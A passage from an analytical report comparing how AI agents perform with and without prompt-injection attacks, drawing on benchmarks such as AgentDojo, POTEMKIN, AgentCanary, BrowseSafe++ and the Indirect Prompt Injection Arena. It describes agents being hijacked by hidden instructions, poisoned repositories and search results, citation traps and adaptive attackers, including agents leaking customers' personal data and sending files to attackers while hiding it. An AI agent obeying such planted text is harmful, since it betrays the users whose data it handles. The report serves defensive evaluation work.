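Neither agent was more secure in every test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leads were large, but GPT-4o's were only 4 to 5 points, and the reported error ranges overlap for the shop banner. The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was safer in any of these tests.

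With the shop pop-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attacker in more than half of the tasks but completed no tasks, compared with 24.0% without attacks. GPT-4o also completed none.

In the retail test, GPT-4o completed both the customer's task and the attacker's in 14.8% of attacked runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 18.0%. In those runs, the agent did what the customer asked but also sent the customer's personal details to the catalogue's owner.

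Boisvert and colleagues then added a guardrail, a second model that reads the conversation and stops the task if it detects an attack. In their main results for GPT-4o in the retail test, the guardrail reduced attack success from 34.8% to 2.0% and task success without an attack from 51.3% to 15.9%. However, the paper's appendix lists the 2.0% and 15.9% figures for a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, it lists smaller drops, from 34.8% to 8.7% in attack success and from 51.3% to 48.1% in task success without an attack.

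The appendix is more likely to be right. It has separate rows for the two models, while the main table leaves out GPT-4o mini, and the same kind of mismatch appears in another row. If the appendix is right, the guardrail lowered GPT-4o's success on ordinary retail tasks by about 3 points instead of 35. Task success fell more under attack, from 39.1% to 29.6%. In the airline test, where both tables agree, the guardrail was a poor tradeoff. It lowered attack success only from 29.3% to 22.7%, and benign task success dropped from 47.3% to 33.3%.

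### How common attacks must be to change the choice

A buyer who has paired results still has to decide how much weight to give each condition. Suppose an airline must choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for customer service, without the guardrail. In the test with a malicious customer, Boisvert and colleagues found:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility (B) | 47.3% | 44.0% |
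| Utility under attack (U) | 32.0% | 39.3% |
| Attack success rate, share of attacked tasks (A) | 29.3% | 2.7% |

GPT-4o does slightly better when customers are honest, and Claude does better when they aren't. The choice between them depends on two quantities the benchmark can't supply. One is the exposure rate, q, which here is the share of conversations with an attacker. The other is the harm of a successful attack, L, measured in completed tasks. If a completed task saves the airline $5 and a successful attack costs it $50, L is 10.

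The average value of an agent per task, again measured in completed tasks, is then:

value = (1 − q) × B + q × (U − L × A)

The first part is the work the agent does for honest customers. The second part is the work it does while under attack, minus the harm from attacks that succeed. If one conversation in ten is an attack and L is 1, the values for 100 tasks are:

- GPT-4o: 0.9 × 47.3 + 0.1 × (32.0 − 29.3) = 42.8 completed tasks
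- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.9 × 44.0 + 0.1 × (39.3 − 2.7) = 43.3 completed tasks

Claude is just ahead. If only one conversation in 100 is an attack, GPT-4o leads by 46.9 to 43.9. To find where the order flips, set the two values equal and solve for q:

q = 3.3 / (3.3 + 7.3 + 26.6 × L)

GPT-4o's benign utility is 3.3 percentage points higher than Claude's, but Claude's utility under attack is 7.3 points higher than GPT-4o's. Their attack success rates differ by 26.6 points.

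| Harm of a successful attack (L) | Exposure rate above which Claude is worth more |
|---|---|
| 0 completed tasks | 31% |
| 1 completed task | 9% |
| 10 completed tasks | 1.2% |
| 1,000 completed tasks | 0.012%, or about one task in 8,000 |

The airline should prefer Claude only once almost a third of its customers are attackers, if successful attacks do no harm beyond the lost work. If a successful attack also cancels the value of ten completed tasks, slightly more than one attacker per 100 customers is enough. So a buyer who expects few attacks can still have good reason to look at results under attack if each successful attack does a lot of harm.

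Both models are long out of date, so the figures illustrate the method and are not a guide for buying one today. The figures are also imprecise. GPT-4o's benign lead of 3.3 points is smaller than the reported error of 4 points on each score, so GPT-4o may have had no real advantage with honest customers. In that case, Claude would be the better choice at any exposure rate above zero. If GPT-4o's true lead was 7.3 points, Claude would become the better choice at 18% exposure instead of 9% when L = 1. Claude's advantage under attack is more certain because the differences there are larger than the reported errors.

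The formula also assumes that every attacker uses the tested attack and that every success does the same harm. A $50 refund and a leak of the whole customer database would need different values of L. Attackers may also seek out whichever agent is easier to fool, which would make q higher for GPT-4o than for Claude.

Still, the formula shows what each kind of report leaves out. A benign benchmark measures only B. A separate security test measures A, usually on different tasks, but not U. A paired test measures all three, and buyers can add their own estimates of q and L.

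### Coding agents in poisoned repositories

A more recent experiment measured how often an agent did its job and stayed safe in the same run. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in copies of 20 real software projects. If the agent ran it, the malicious code sent a system file to a server that stood in for the attacker's. The experimenters counted an attack as successful when the file arrived.

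The main experiment ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness 1,920 times, about 480 for each of four kinds of user request: install the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. Every run contained the malicious code, so attack success rates are shares of all runs.

| Task | Completed | Attack succeeded | Completed and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the project | 73.4% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
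| Run the tests | 68.7% | 45.5% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 48.3% | 8.6% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 45.8% | 14.8% | 36.7% |

When asked to run the tests, the agent succeeded in 68.7% of runs, but in about half of those it also sent the file to the attacker. Running tests looks like one of the agent's strengths if only completion is measured, but it was the agent's worst task by the share of runs that were both successful and safe, at 34.9%.

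The agent read the malicious file slightly less often when running tests than when installing the project, so more exposure to the attack doesn't explain the difference. In one project, it inspected an installation file, noticed the suspicious code and warned the user. When asked to run that project's tests, it treated a poisoned test file as something to execute and gave no warning. Overall, it warned the user in 9.4% of test runs, compared with 34.9% of installations.

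Doing less work can also make an agent look safer. Attacks succeeded less often with very terse requests (20.5%) than with standard ones (25.8%). In one project, a standard request led the agent to make 52 tool calls and start six sets of tests, one of which contained the attack. The agent was no more careful with a terse version of the same request, but it made only 37 tool calls, started two sets of tests, and stopped before it reached the malicious code.

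The harness also made a large difference. When GPT-5.4 had no extra instructions, attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, another coding harness. The study also found that the agent completed fewer tasks in OpenCode, so part of the apparent security may again come from doing less.

This experiment has no runs on clean copies of the projects, so it can't show whether the malicious code made the agent worse at its job. An agent that failed to fix a bug might also have failed without an attacker.

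The completion figures are also uncertain. For Codex without extra instructions, the paper reports a completion rate of 64.3% in one table and 36.8% in another. The second table also shows no completed tasks in 610 runs by Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests a broken success check more than an agent that failed every task. The attack success rates agree between the tables, so the finding that test runs were the most dangerous is more reliable than the exact share of safe successes.

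### What the comparison can establish

A paired test can establish how a particular attack affects particular tasks in a particular harness, but it needs enough runs because agents' behavior varies from run to run. In AgentDojo, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better under attack, most likely by chance.

Reusing tasks makes the results look more precise than they are. AgentDojo's margin of error for GPT-4o's benign utility is 3.6 points, which is what 629 independent cases would give. But the benchmark has only 97 different user tasks, each paired with several attacker goals. Treating those 97 tasks as the sample gives a margin of about 9 points for how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. *GRAD* likewise warns that several attacks on one user task are not independent tasks.

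*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding threatening words to the names of AgentDojo's harmless tools barely changed the attack success rate but may have shifted benign utility. A tester who renames tools between runs with and without an attacker could therefore mistake the effect of the names for the effect of the attack.

Even a carefully paired test provides little information about attacks it didn't include. Sakib and colleagues showed this by putting the same attack text in two places, a tool's output and the tool description given to the model, while keeping the user tasks, attacker goals and success checks the same.

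| Model | Attack success rate, text in tool output | Attack success rate, text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 18% to 41%, depending on the workplace |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Gemini-3-Flash ranks above GPT-4.1 in the first column and below it in the second, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on which column they saw. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, 35 changed order when the attack moved. But most models had no large hidden weakness. For the median model, the higher of the two attack success rates was only 1.4 points above the rate for tool outputs, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for much of the average increase of 9.1 points.

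A determined attacker would also change the text of the attack. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks better than its predecessor did, but new attacks written for it succeeded much more often than the earlier ones.

Testing every attack in every location would take many runs, but results from one kind of task can guide what to test in the next. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four task suites to predict whether attacks in the fourth would succeed more often through tool outputs or tool descriptions. They were right 76.9% of the time. Attacking only the predicted location succeeded 44.0% of the time on average, compared with 37.5% for always attacking tool outputs and 46.5% for always attacking the more vulnerable location. With only 13 models, the improvement over always attacking tool outputs could be due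 to chance.

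## Comparisons across models: does ordinary skill predict security?

If the agents that do best without an attacker also do best with one, buyers can choose from a leaderboard that doesn't include attacks and save the cost of running them. In AgentDojo's early results, however, the more capable models of 2024 were generally easier to hijack. Later studies have reported everything from almost no relationship between skill and security to a very close one. Their results differ partly because they used different models and attacks, and partly because they measured skill and security differently.

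### How closely two rankings agree

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings of the same agents are. The most common version, Spearman's rho, is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it for n agents, rank them on both tests, find the difference d between each agent's two ranks, and use this formula (which assumes no ties):

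rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* gives a small example with data. The paper's software, POTEMKIN, sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. In one test, five agents built on 2024 models searched for evidence and judged whether claims were true. Each search returned ten passages, and in the harshest version the attacker had written five of them. The error rates below exclude attacked cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

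| Agent | Error without an attack | Rank | Error with poisoned results | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1 | 58.0% | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 2 | 55.3% | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 3 | 76.2% | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 4 | 36.2% | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 5 | 66.2% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so rho = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fourth in the benign ranking but first in resistance to attack, so a buyer who used the benign ranking would have passed over it.

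Five models are too few to conclude much from this. If skill and security were unrelated, chance would give a rho of at least 0.9 or at most −0.9 about 8% of the time. The benign ranks also depend on very small differences. If each agent judged the test's 150 claims once, Claude made only five more mistakes than GPT-4o.

Rho also varies with the number of false passages. It is −0.3 when one passage out of ten is false and −0.5 when three are. An attack can reorder these five agents, but the data can't show how often that happens in general.

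### Looking safe by doing little

POTEMKIN's second attack wastes the agent's time. The agent has to write a literature review using a database of 9,878 real papers, to which the attacker has added fake ones. The fakes cite one another in a circle, so an agent that follows their references loops until it gives up or runs out of steps, even if it doesn't believe anything false.

The researchers recorded how often each agent entered the trap. They also counted the runs in which it used the tools properly, meaning that it opened at least one paper and looked up at least one reference list.

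| Agent | Entered the trap, all runs | Runs with proper tool use | Entered the trap, those runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |

Llama 3 hardly used the tools, so its wide lead in safety is weak evidence that it can resist an attack. It typically wrote its answer from the search results without looking up any references. In the eight runs where it did use the tools properly, it entered the trap seven times. Eight runs are too few for a reliable rate, and the paper sensibly recommends treating such an agent as untested.

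The researchers also ran Llama 3 in a harness that makes the model review its own attempts and try again. The model used the tools more often in this harness, and the share of runs in which it fell for the most convincing fakes rose from 4.7% to 14.7%.

An agent that obeys a hidden instruction but cannot carry it out shows a capability failure, like those suspected in AgentDojo's weakest models. Such failures make more skilled agents look less secure by comparison. Suppose a strong agent obeys a hidden instruction in 30% of runs and succeeds in carrying it out in 90% of those. A weak agent obeys in 60% of runs but succeeds in only 30% of those. The attack success rate is 27% for the strong agent and 18% for the weak one, although the weak agent obeys the attacker twice as often.

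Capability failures can also distort trends. When the researchers repeated the trap test on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average entry rate was 72.7%. The paper describes this as essentially unchanged since 2024, but that is true only if the earlier average excludes Llama 3. With Llama 3 included, the earlier average was 59%, which makes the newer models appear worse.

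The same problem affects a comparison of the two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered 58.0% of the traps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet entered 25.3%. But the older model entered 50.9% when it used the tools properly, so much of the apparent decline in security may come from the newer model doing more research.

### Does resisting one attack predict resisting another?

The paper concludes that resistance to poisoned search results and resistance to citation traps are independent. The researchers trained a statistical model on the features of runs to predict whether one attack would succeed, then used it to predict whether the other would. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other.

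This suggests that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. It doesn't show whether the same agents tend to resist both, which a buyer would want to know. The paper says the agents' ranks invert from one attack to the other, but its figures don't support this. Rho between the harshest search attack and the trap is 0.8 for the 2024 models and 0.5 for the newer ones. For the 2024 models, it is 0.7 when only the runs with proper tool use are counted.

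Five agents are too few to establish either agreement or independence. Even if the correlation were moderate, some agents could still fall far from the trend. For example, Qwen3.5-397B was in the middle of the newer group on poisoned search results, with an error rate of 46.5%, but it entered 99.0% of the traps.

### Equal skill and unequal resistance

Among more recent models, security can vary widely even when skill is nearly the same. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models advice from GPT-5, which played a malicious adviser. The adviser had the right answer and sent a message at every step to steer the model away from it. They told the models only that the messages were suggestions from an external adviser.

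The agent faced three kinds of task. In web navigation, it had to find a safe game download among pages copied from real malware sites. In online shopping, it had to choose the best of several real listings and avoid a scam. In code merging, it had to pick from four proposed changes the one that fixed a security flaw.

| Task | Success without advice | Success with malicious advice | Drop in percentage points |
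|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 50 |
| Online shopping | 67.8% | 21.7% | 46 |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 26 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the models' scores without advice were almost equal, but their scores with malicious advice were not:

| Model | Success without advice | Success with malicious advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 25.0% |
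| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 30.0% |

DeepSeek and Gemini are 1 point apart in the first column and 22 points apart in the second. In web navigation, both had perfect scores without advice, but under attack Gemini scored 75% and DeepSeek 25%. Resistance also depended on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in web navigation but only from 70% to 60% in code merging.

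Robinson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.28 between scores with and without malicious advice, across 18 combinations of model and task type. They conclude that the two don't correlate, which is too strong, because with 18 data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The tests were also small, with four web tasks, ten shopping tasks and ten code tasks, so a single web task changes a model's score by 25 points.

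The six models' benign scores are also within 7 points of one another, so their order is largely noise and can't predict security. The study therefore can't show whether much weaker models would be less secure. It does show that a benign score is a poor guide to security when the candidates have similar scores, as the leading models on a leaderboard often do.

A follow-up test suggests a reason. Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could usually tell bad advice from good when asked, but they often followed the bad advice anyway. A benign benchmark can show that a model has good judgement, but not whether it will use that judgement when somebody is pushing it towards a mistake.

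### AgentCanary's correlation of 0.94

The strongest evidence that skill and security go together comes from *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 496 basic tasks and some harder variants. The models had working tools such as email, files and a simulated bank. The tests covered five sources of danger: a malicious user, outside content, a poisoned skill, a corrupted memory, and the agent's own poor judgement with no attacker involved.

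A judge model read the record of each run and gave up to three scores. Outcome safety measures whether the agent avoided causing harm. Security awareness measures whether it recognised the danger. Task utility measures how well it did the user's legitimate work. Separating the first two is useful because an agent can avoid harm without noticing an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored above 95 for outcome safety but below 25 for awareness when instructions were hidden in outside content.

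Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between models' scores for overall security and task utility, and concluded that safety and usefulness are aligned. The rank correlation is almost as high, at 0.92. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in both security and utility, and Qwen3.6-Plus came second in both.

Some of this agreement arises because the overall security score includes the utility score. Utility has a weight of 0.2 for three of the five entry points and zero for the other two, so it makes up 12% of the total. This matters little, because outcome safety alone still has a correlation of 0.93 with utility.

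The study's definition of utility is a more serious concern. Every task used to score utility contains some danger, and the scoring rules give credit for completing the work "without unsafe execution", so an agent that causes harm can lose marks for both safety and utility. The study has no matching runs without the danger, so it can't show how well scores on benign tasks would have predicted safety.

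The correlation is much weaker when the user's task is easier to separate from the attack. The table below uses the most successful version of the hidden-instruction attack, in which the attacker claims the text is important. An unsafe outcome is a run with an outcome safety score of 0.5 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task utility | Unsafe outcomes, share of attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
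| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.7 | 24.9% |
| GLM-5 | 93.3 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.5 | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 70.8 | 27.1% |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between outcome safety and utility in this test is 0.23, and the rank correlation is about zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the user's work better than GPT-5.4 but caused harm in almost two in five runs. Ten of the models had utility scores between 86 and 94, so this is another case where small differences in skill predict little about security.

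In tasks with corrupted memories, the correlation between outcome safety and utility is 0.76. A phrase in the user's request triggers a harmful rule stored in the agent's memory. Because the same request sets the task and triggers the rule, an agent that does badly on either safety or utility may also score low on the other.

A fifth of the overall security score behind the 0.94 comes from tasks with no attacker, such as an ambiguous request to delete files, and good judgement on these is arguably part of ordinary skill. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also ranked first. Leaving that model out of the comparison lowers the correlation between outcome safety and utility only from 0.93 to 0.92, so any bias towards its own outputs doesn't explain the result.

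Even when utility and security are highly correlated across models, closely ranked models can be in opposite orders on the two measures. The models ranked fifth to eighth for overall security are in reverse order for utility. MiniMax-M2.5 scores 2 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on utility but 8 points lower on security.

Li and colleagues provide good evidence that weak models are often also insecure. GLM-4.7-Flash had the lowest overall security score and the second-lowest utility, with unsafe outcomes in 61.7% of tasks on average. Its limited ability evidently didn't prevent harm, perhaps because many of the harmful actions, such as deleting a file, are easy to carry out.

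### Comparing security with a separate skill test

A fairer comparison uses skill scores from a test with no attacks. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 34 models. Its benchmark, b³, comes from the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute. It freezes an agent when the attacker's text arrives and scores the model's next response. The researchers selected the 210 most effective attacks from 194,331 written by players of an online game.

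Bazinska and colleagues compared the results with a general index of agent skill from the testing company Artificial Analysis. More capable models were clearly more secure overall, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, ranked first. Within model families, larger versions weren't reliably more secure, but letting a model reason before it answered usually improved security.

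The choice of attacks may have strengthened the correlation. The game's players attacked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers kept the attacks that worked best on those seven. Nobody had written attacks against the newer models, which also tend to be more capable. In a large public competition in 2026, people attacked the tested models directly, and capability correlated only weakly with robustness.

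### Current models and different attackers

The newest models appear in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard of 22 models from late 2026. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. It took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones its staff had found in real products. The rates below are shares of attacked test runs.

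| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

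The models with the lowest rates are all among the most capable, which fits the broad pattern in AgentCanary and b³. Their order is harder to predict from benign scores. Claude Fable 5.2 led two of the coding tests in the first section but is fourth here, while Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the business automation test, is first. Benign leaderboards rank models differently, so a buyer using one to judge security would have to know which one to trust.

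Newer versions are often more secure, but not always. Grok's rate fell from 91.4% to 33.3% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, while Kimi's rose from 31.4% to 50.0% between K3 and K3.1 Pro.

The ranking also depends on who the attacker is. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which the user is the attacker and seeks help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of two models that withstood every attempt, but hidden attacks in *FrontierBreach* succeeded against it a third of the time. Refusing a dangerous request from a user is a different skill from ignoring a stranger's instructions in a document, so the two results are consistent.

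Grok 4.5 shows a similar gap. It had by far the highest attack success rate in *FrontierBreach*, but when given malicious advice in Robinson and colleagues' study, it did as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than three other models.

Even the way an attacker delivers the same kind of request can change how models rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked a group of commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods.

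A model's security can also vary widely with its environment. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

Security scores also vary with the harness. Li and colleagues ran eight of their models in three harnesses. In OpenClaw, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar overall security scores (62.3 and 59.0), but in Hermes, GLM-5 scored 71.7 and DeepSeek 43.8. Part of DeepSeek's drop came from Hermes's stricter rules for using tools, which ended more of its runs early. Skill scores from one harness may therefore appear weakly related to security scores from another, even if skill and security are closely related.

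### What a better comparison would need

Counting capability failures as safety makes weak agents look secure, which lowers the measured correlation between skill and security. AgentCanary's definition of utility raises the correlation because it deducts utility points when an agent causes harm. A study can make either error and still report its results accurately, so readers need to know how it scored utility and security before they can interpret the size of the correlation.

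To avoid both errors, a tester would run each agent on the same tasks with and without attacks, in the same harness, and check for capability failures. None of the comparisons in this section does all of this. POTEMKIN comes closest, because its trap test has both clean runs and a check on tool use. But for the clean runs, it reports only that no agent entered a trap, not how well each agent did the literature review.

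The comparison also needs enough models. With 12, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, while with 30, about 0.36 is enough. Several of the models should be similar in skill, because buyers seldom need help choosing between the best and worst models on a leaderboard.

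## Competitions and attackers that adapt

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks, which a tester writes in advance and uses unchanged on every agent. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can try something else. To imitate this, testers use adaptive attacks, in which a person or another model revises the attack based on how the agent behaves.

### How a fixed attack set ages

In 2024, AgentDojo's "important message" attack hijacked GPT-4o in roughly half of attacked runs. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tried the same attack on newer models, and it succeeded in 10.4% of cases against the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5.

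AutoPI, an automated attacker built by Damianakis and Psounis, achieved its goal in more than 70% of AgentDojo's cases, although the figures above make the newer models look fairly secure. For each case, a language model writes an attack using each method in a published catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection. It then diagnoses why attacks failed and writes new versions. AutoPI can make several hundred attempts per case, and it sees the agent's tool calls and replies but not its internal workings.

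Training a model to resist known attacks can inflate its score, as described earlier, and may make it more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment that added automatically generated attacks, most of which followed two templates, to a model's training. Training on them raised the success rate of a different family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Fixed attacks can also make defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

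### The same tasks with original and revised attacks

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on current web agents. They collected hidden instructions, mostly from live websites, and gave seven agents 1,024 tasks on pages containing these instructions. If the original attack failed, other models used the agent's response to rewrite it, for up to 64 attempts in total.

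| Agent | Tasks in which the original attack succeeded | Tasks in which any of up to 64 attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

With the original attacks, Kimi K2 looks almost as secure as GPT-5.5, differing by one task out of 1,024. With revised attacks, the difference is 30 percentage points, and Kimi K2 is the most vulnerable of the seven agents. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks fourth against the original attacks but has a wide lead against the revised ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.33, too low to mean much with seven agents. Nearly all the original attacks fail, so a few lucky successes determine the ranking they produce.

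The type of harm matters too. Some attacks were designed only to change the agent's answer, while others were designed to make it change something, such as a file or a message. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks succeeded in 40.6% of tasks targeting the answer and 7.9% of the others. Against Kimi K2, they succeeded in more than 90% of both.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the second column also gives the attacker 64 chances instead of one. A test that separates the two effects needs an attacker that gets the same number of chances but learns nothing from them. Security Arena, described below, includes such a test.

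### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Human attackers can try strategies that a language model would refuse to write. The largest body of evidence from human attackers comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

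Each scenario starts partway through a conversation in which a user has given the agent an ordinary job, such as checking for urgent emails. The participant writes one piece of text that an outsider could control, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. The agent then takes one turn. In most scenarios, the attempt succeeds only if the agent carries out the harmful action and its reply gives the user no sign of the attack. Software checks the action, and a language model scores the reply.

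Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.0% and 1.3%. These results cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a pilot. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those its reply failed to hide the attack. The 16% figure is more relevant to a user who cares about the stolen file and not about whether the agent mentions it.

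The participants also knew more than most real attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger usually knows neither. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over everyone who took part. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, and an expert might do much better than the average.

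#### Who ran it and who paid

The AI security company Gray Swan hosted the competition and wrote the paper. The UK AI Security Institute and leading AI developers sponsored it. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. All three had models in the test.

This gives developers some influence over a test of their own products, and Anthropic's models performed best. The organisers limited one source of bias by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. These steps don't prevent bias in the choice of scenarios, where a developer's advice could matter most, but nothing in the results suggests that the choice favoured any developer.

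#### Capability and robustness

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the result is compatible with a fairly strong link or none.

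A capability score is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its security more than its general ability does. GPQA Diamond doesn't test agents, however, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether a benign agent benchmark would predict security any better.

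### What a rate per attempt means for a persistent attacker

An attack success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can often try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

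| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On these figures, an attacker would need eight attempts for an even chance of success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Opus 4.5. The more secure model gives its user more time to respond, which helps if someone notices the failed attacks.

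Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic if some situations are much harder to attack than others. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or around 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the shortfall, but the pattern also fits a model that has a few weak spots and resists almost all attacks elsewhere.

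The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface fit the same pattern. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would make at least one success in 200 attempts practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

The formula is too optimistic if the attacker learns from failure, because later attempts then have a better chance than the first.

### How much attackers gain by learning

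*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces Security Arena, a benchmark in which one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. In one of them, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can read the defender's earlier responses. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, as if the attacker had opened a new session each time.

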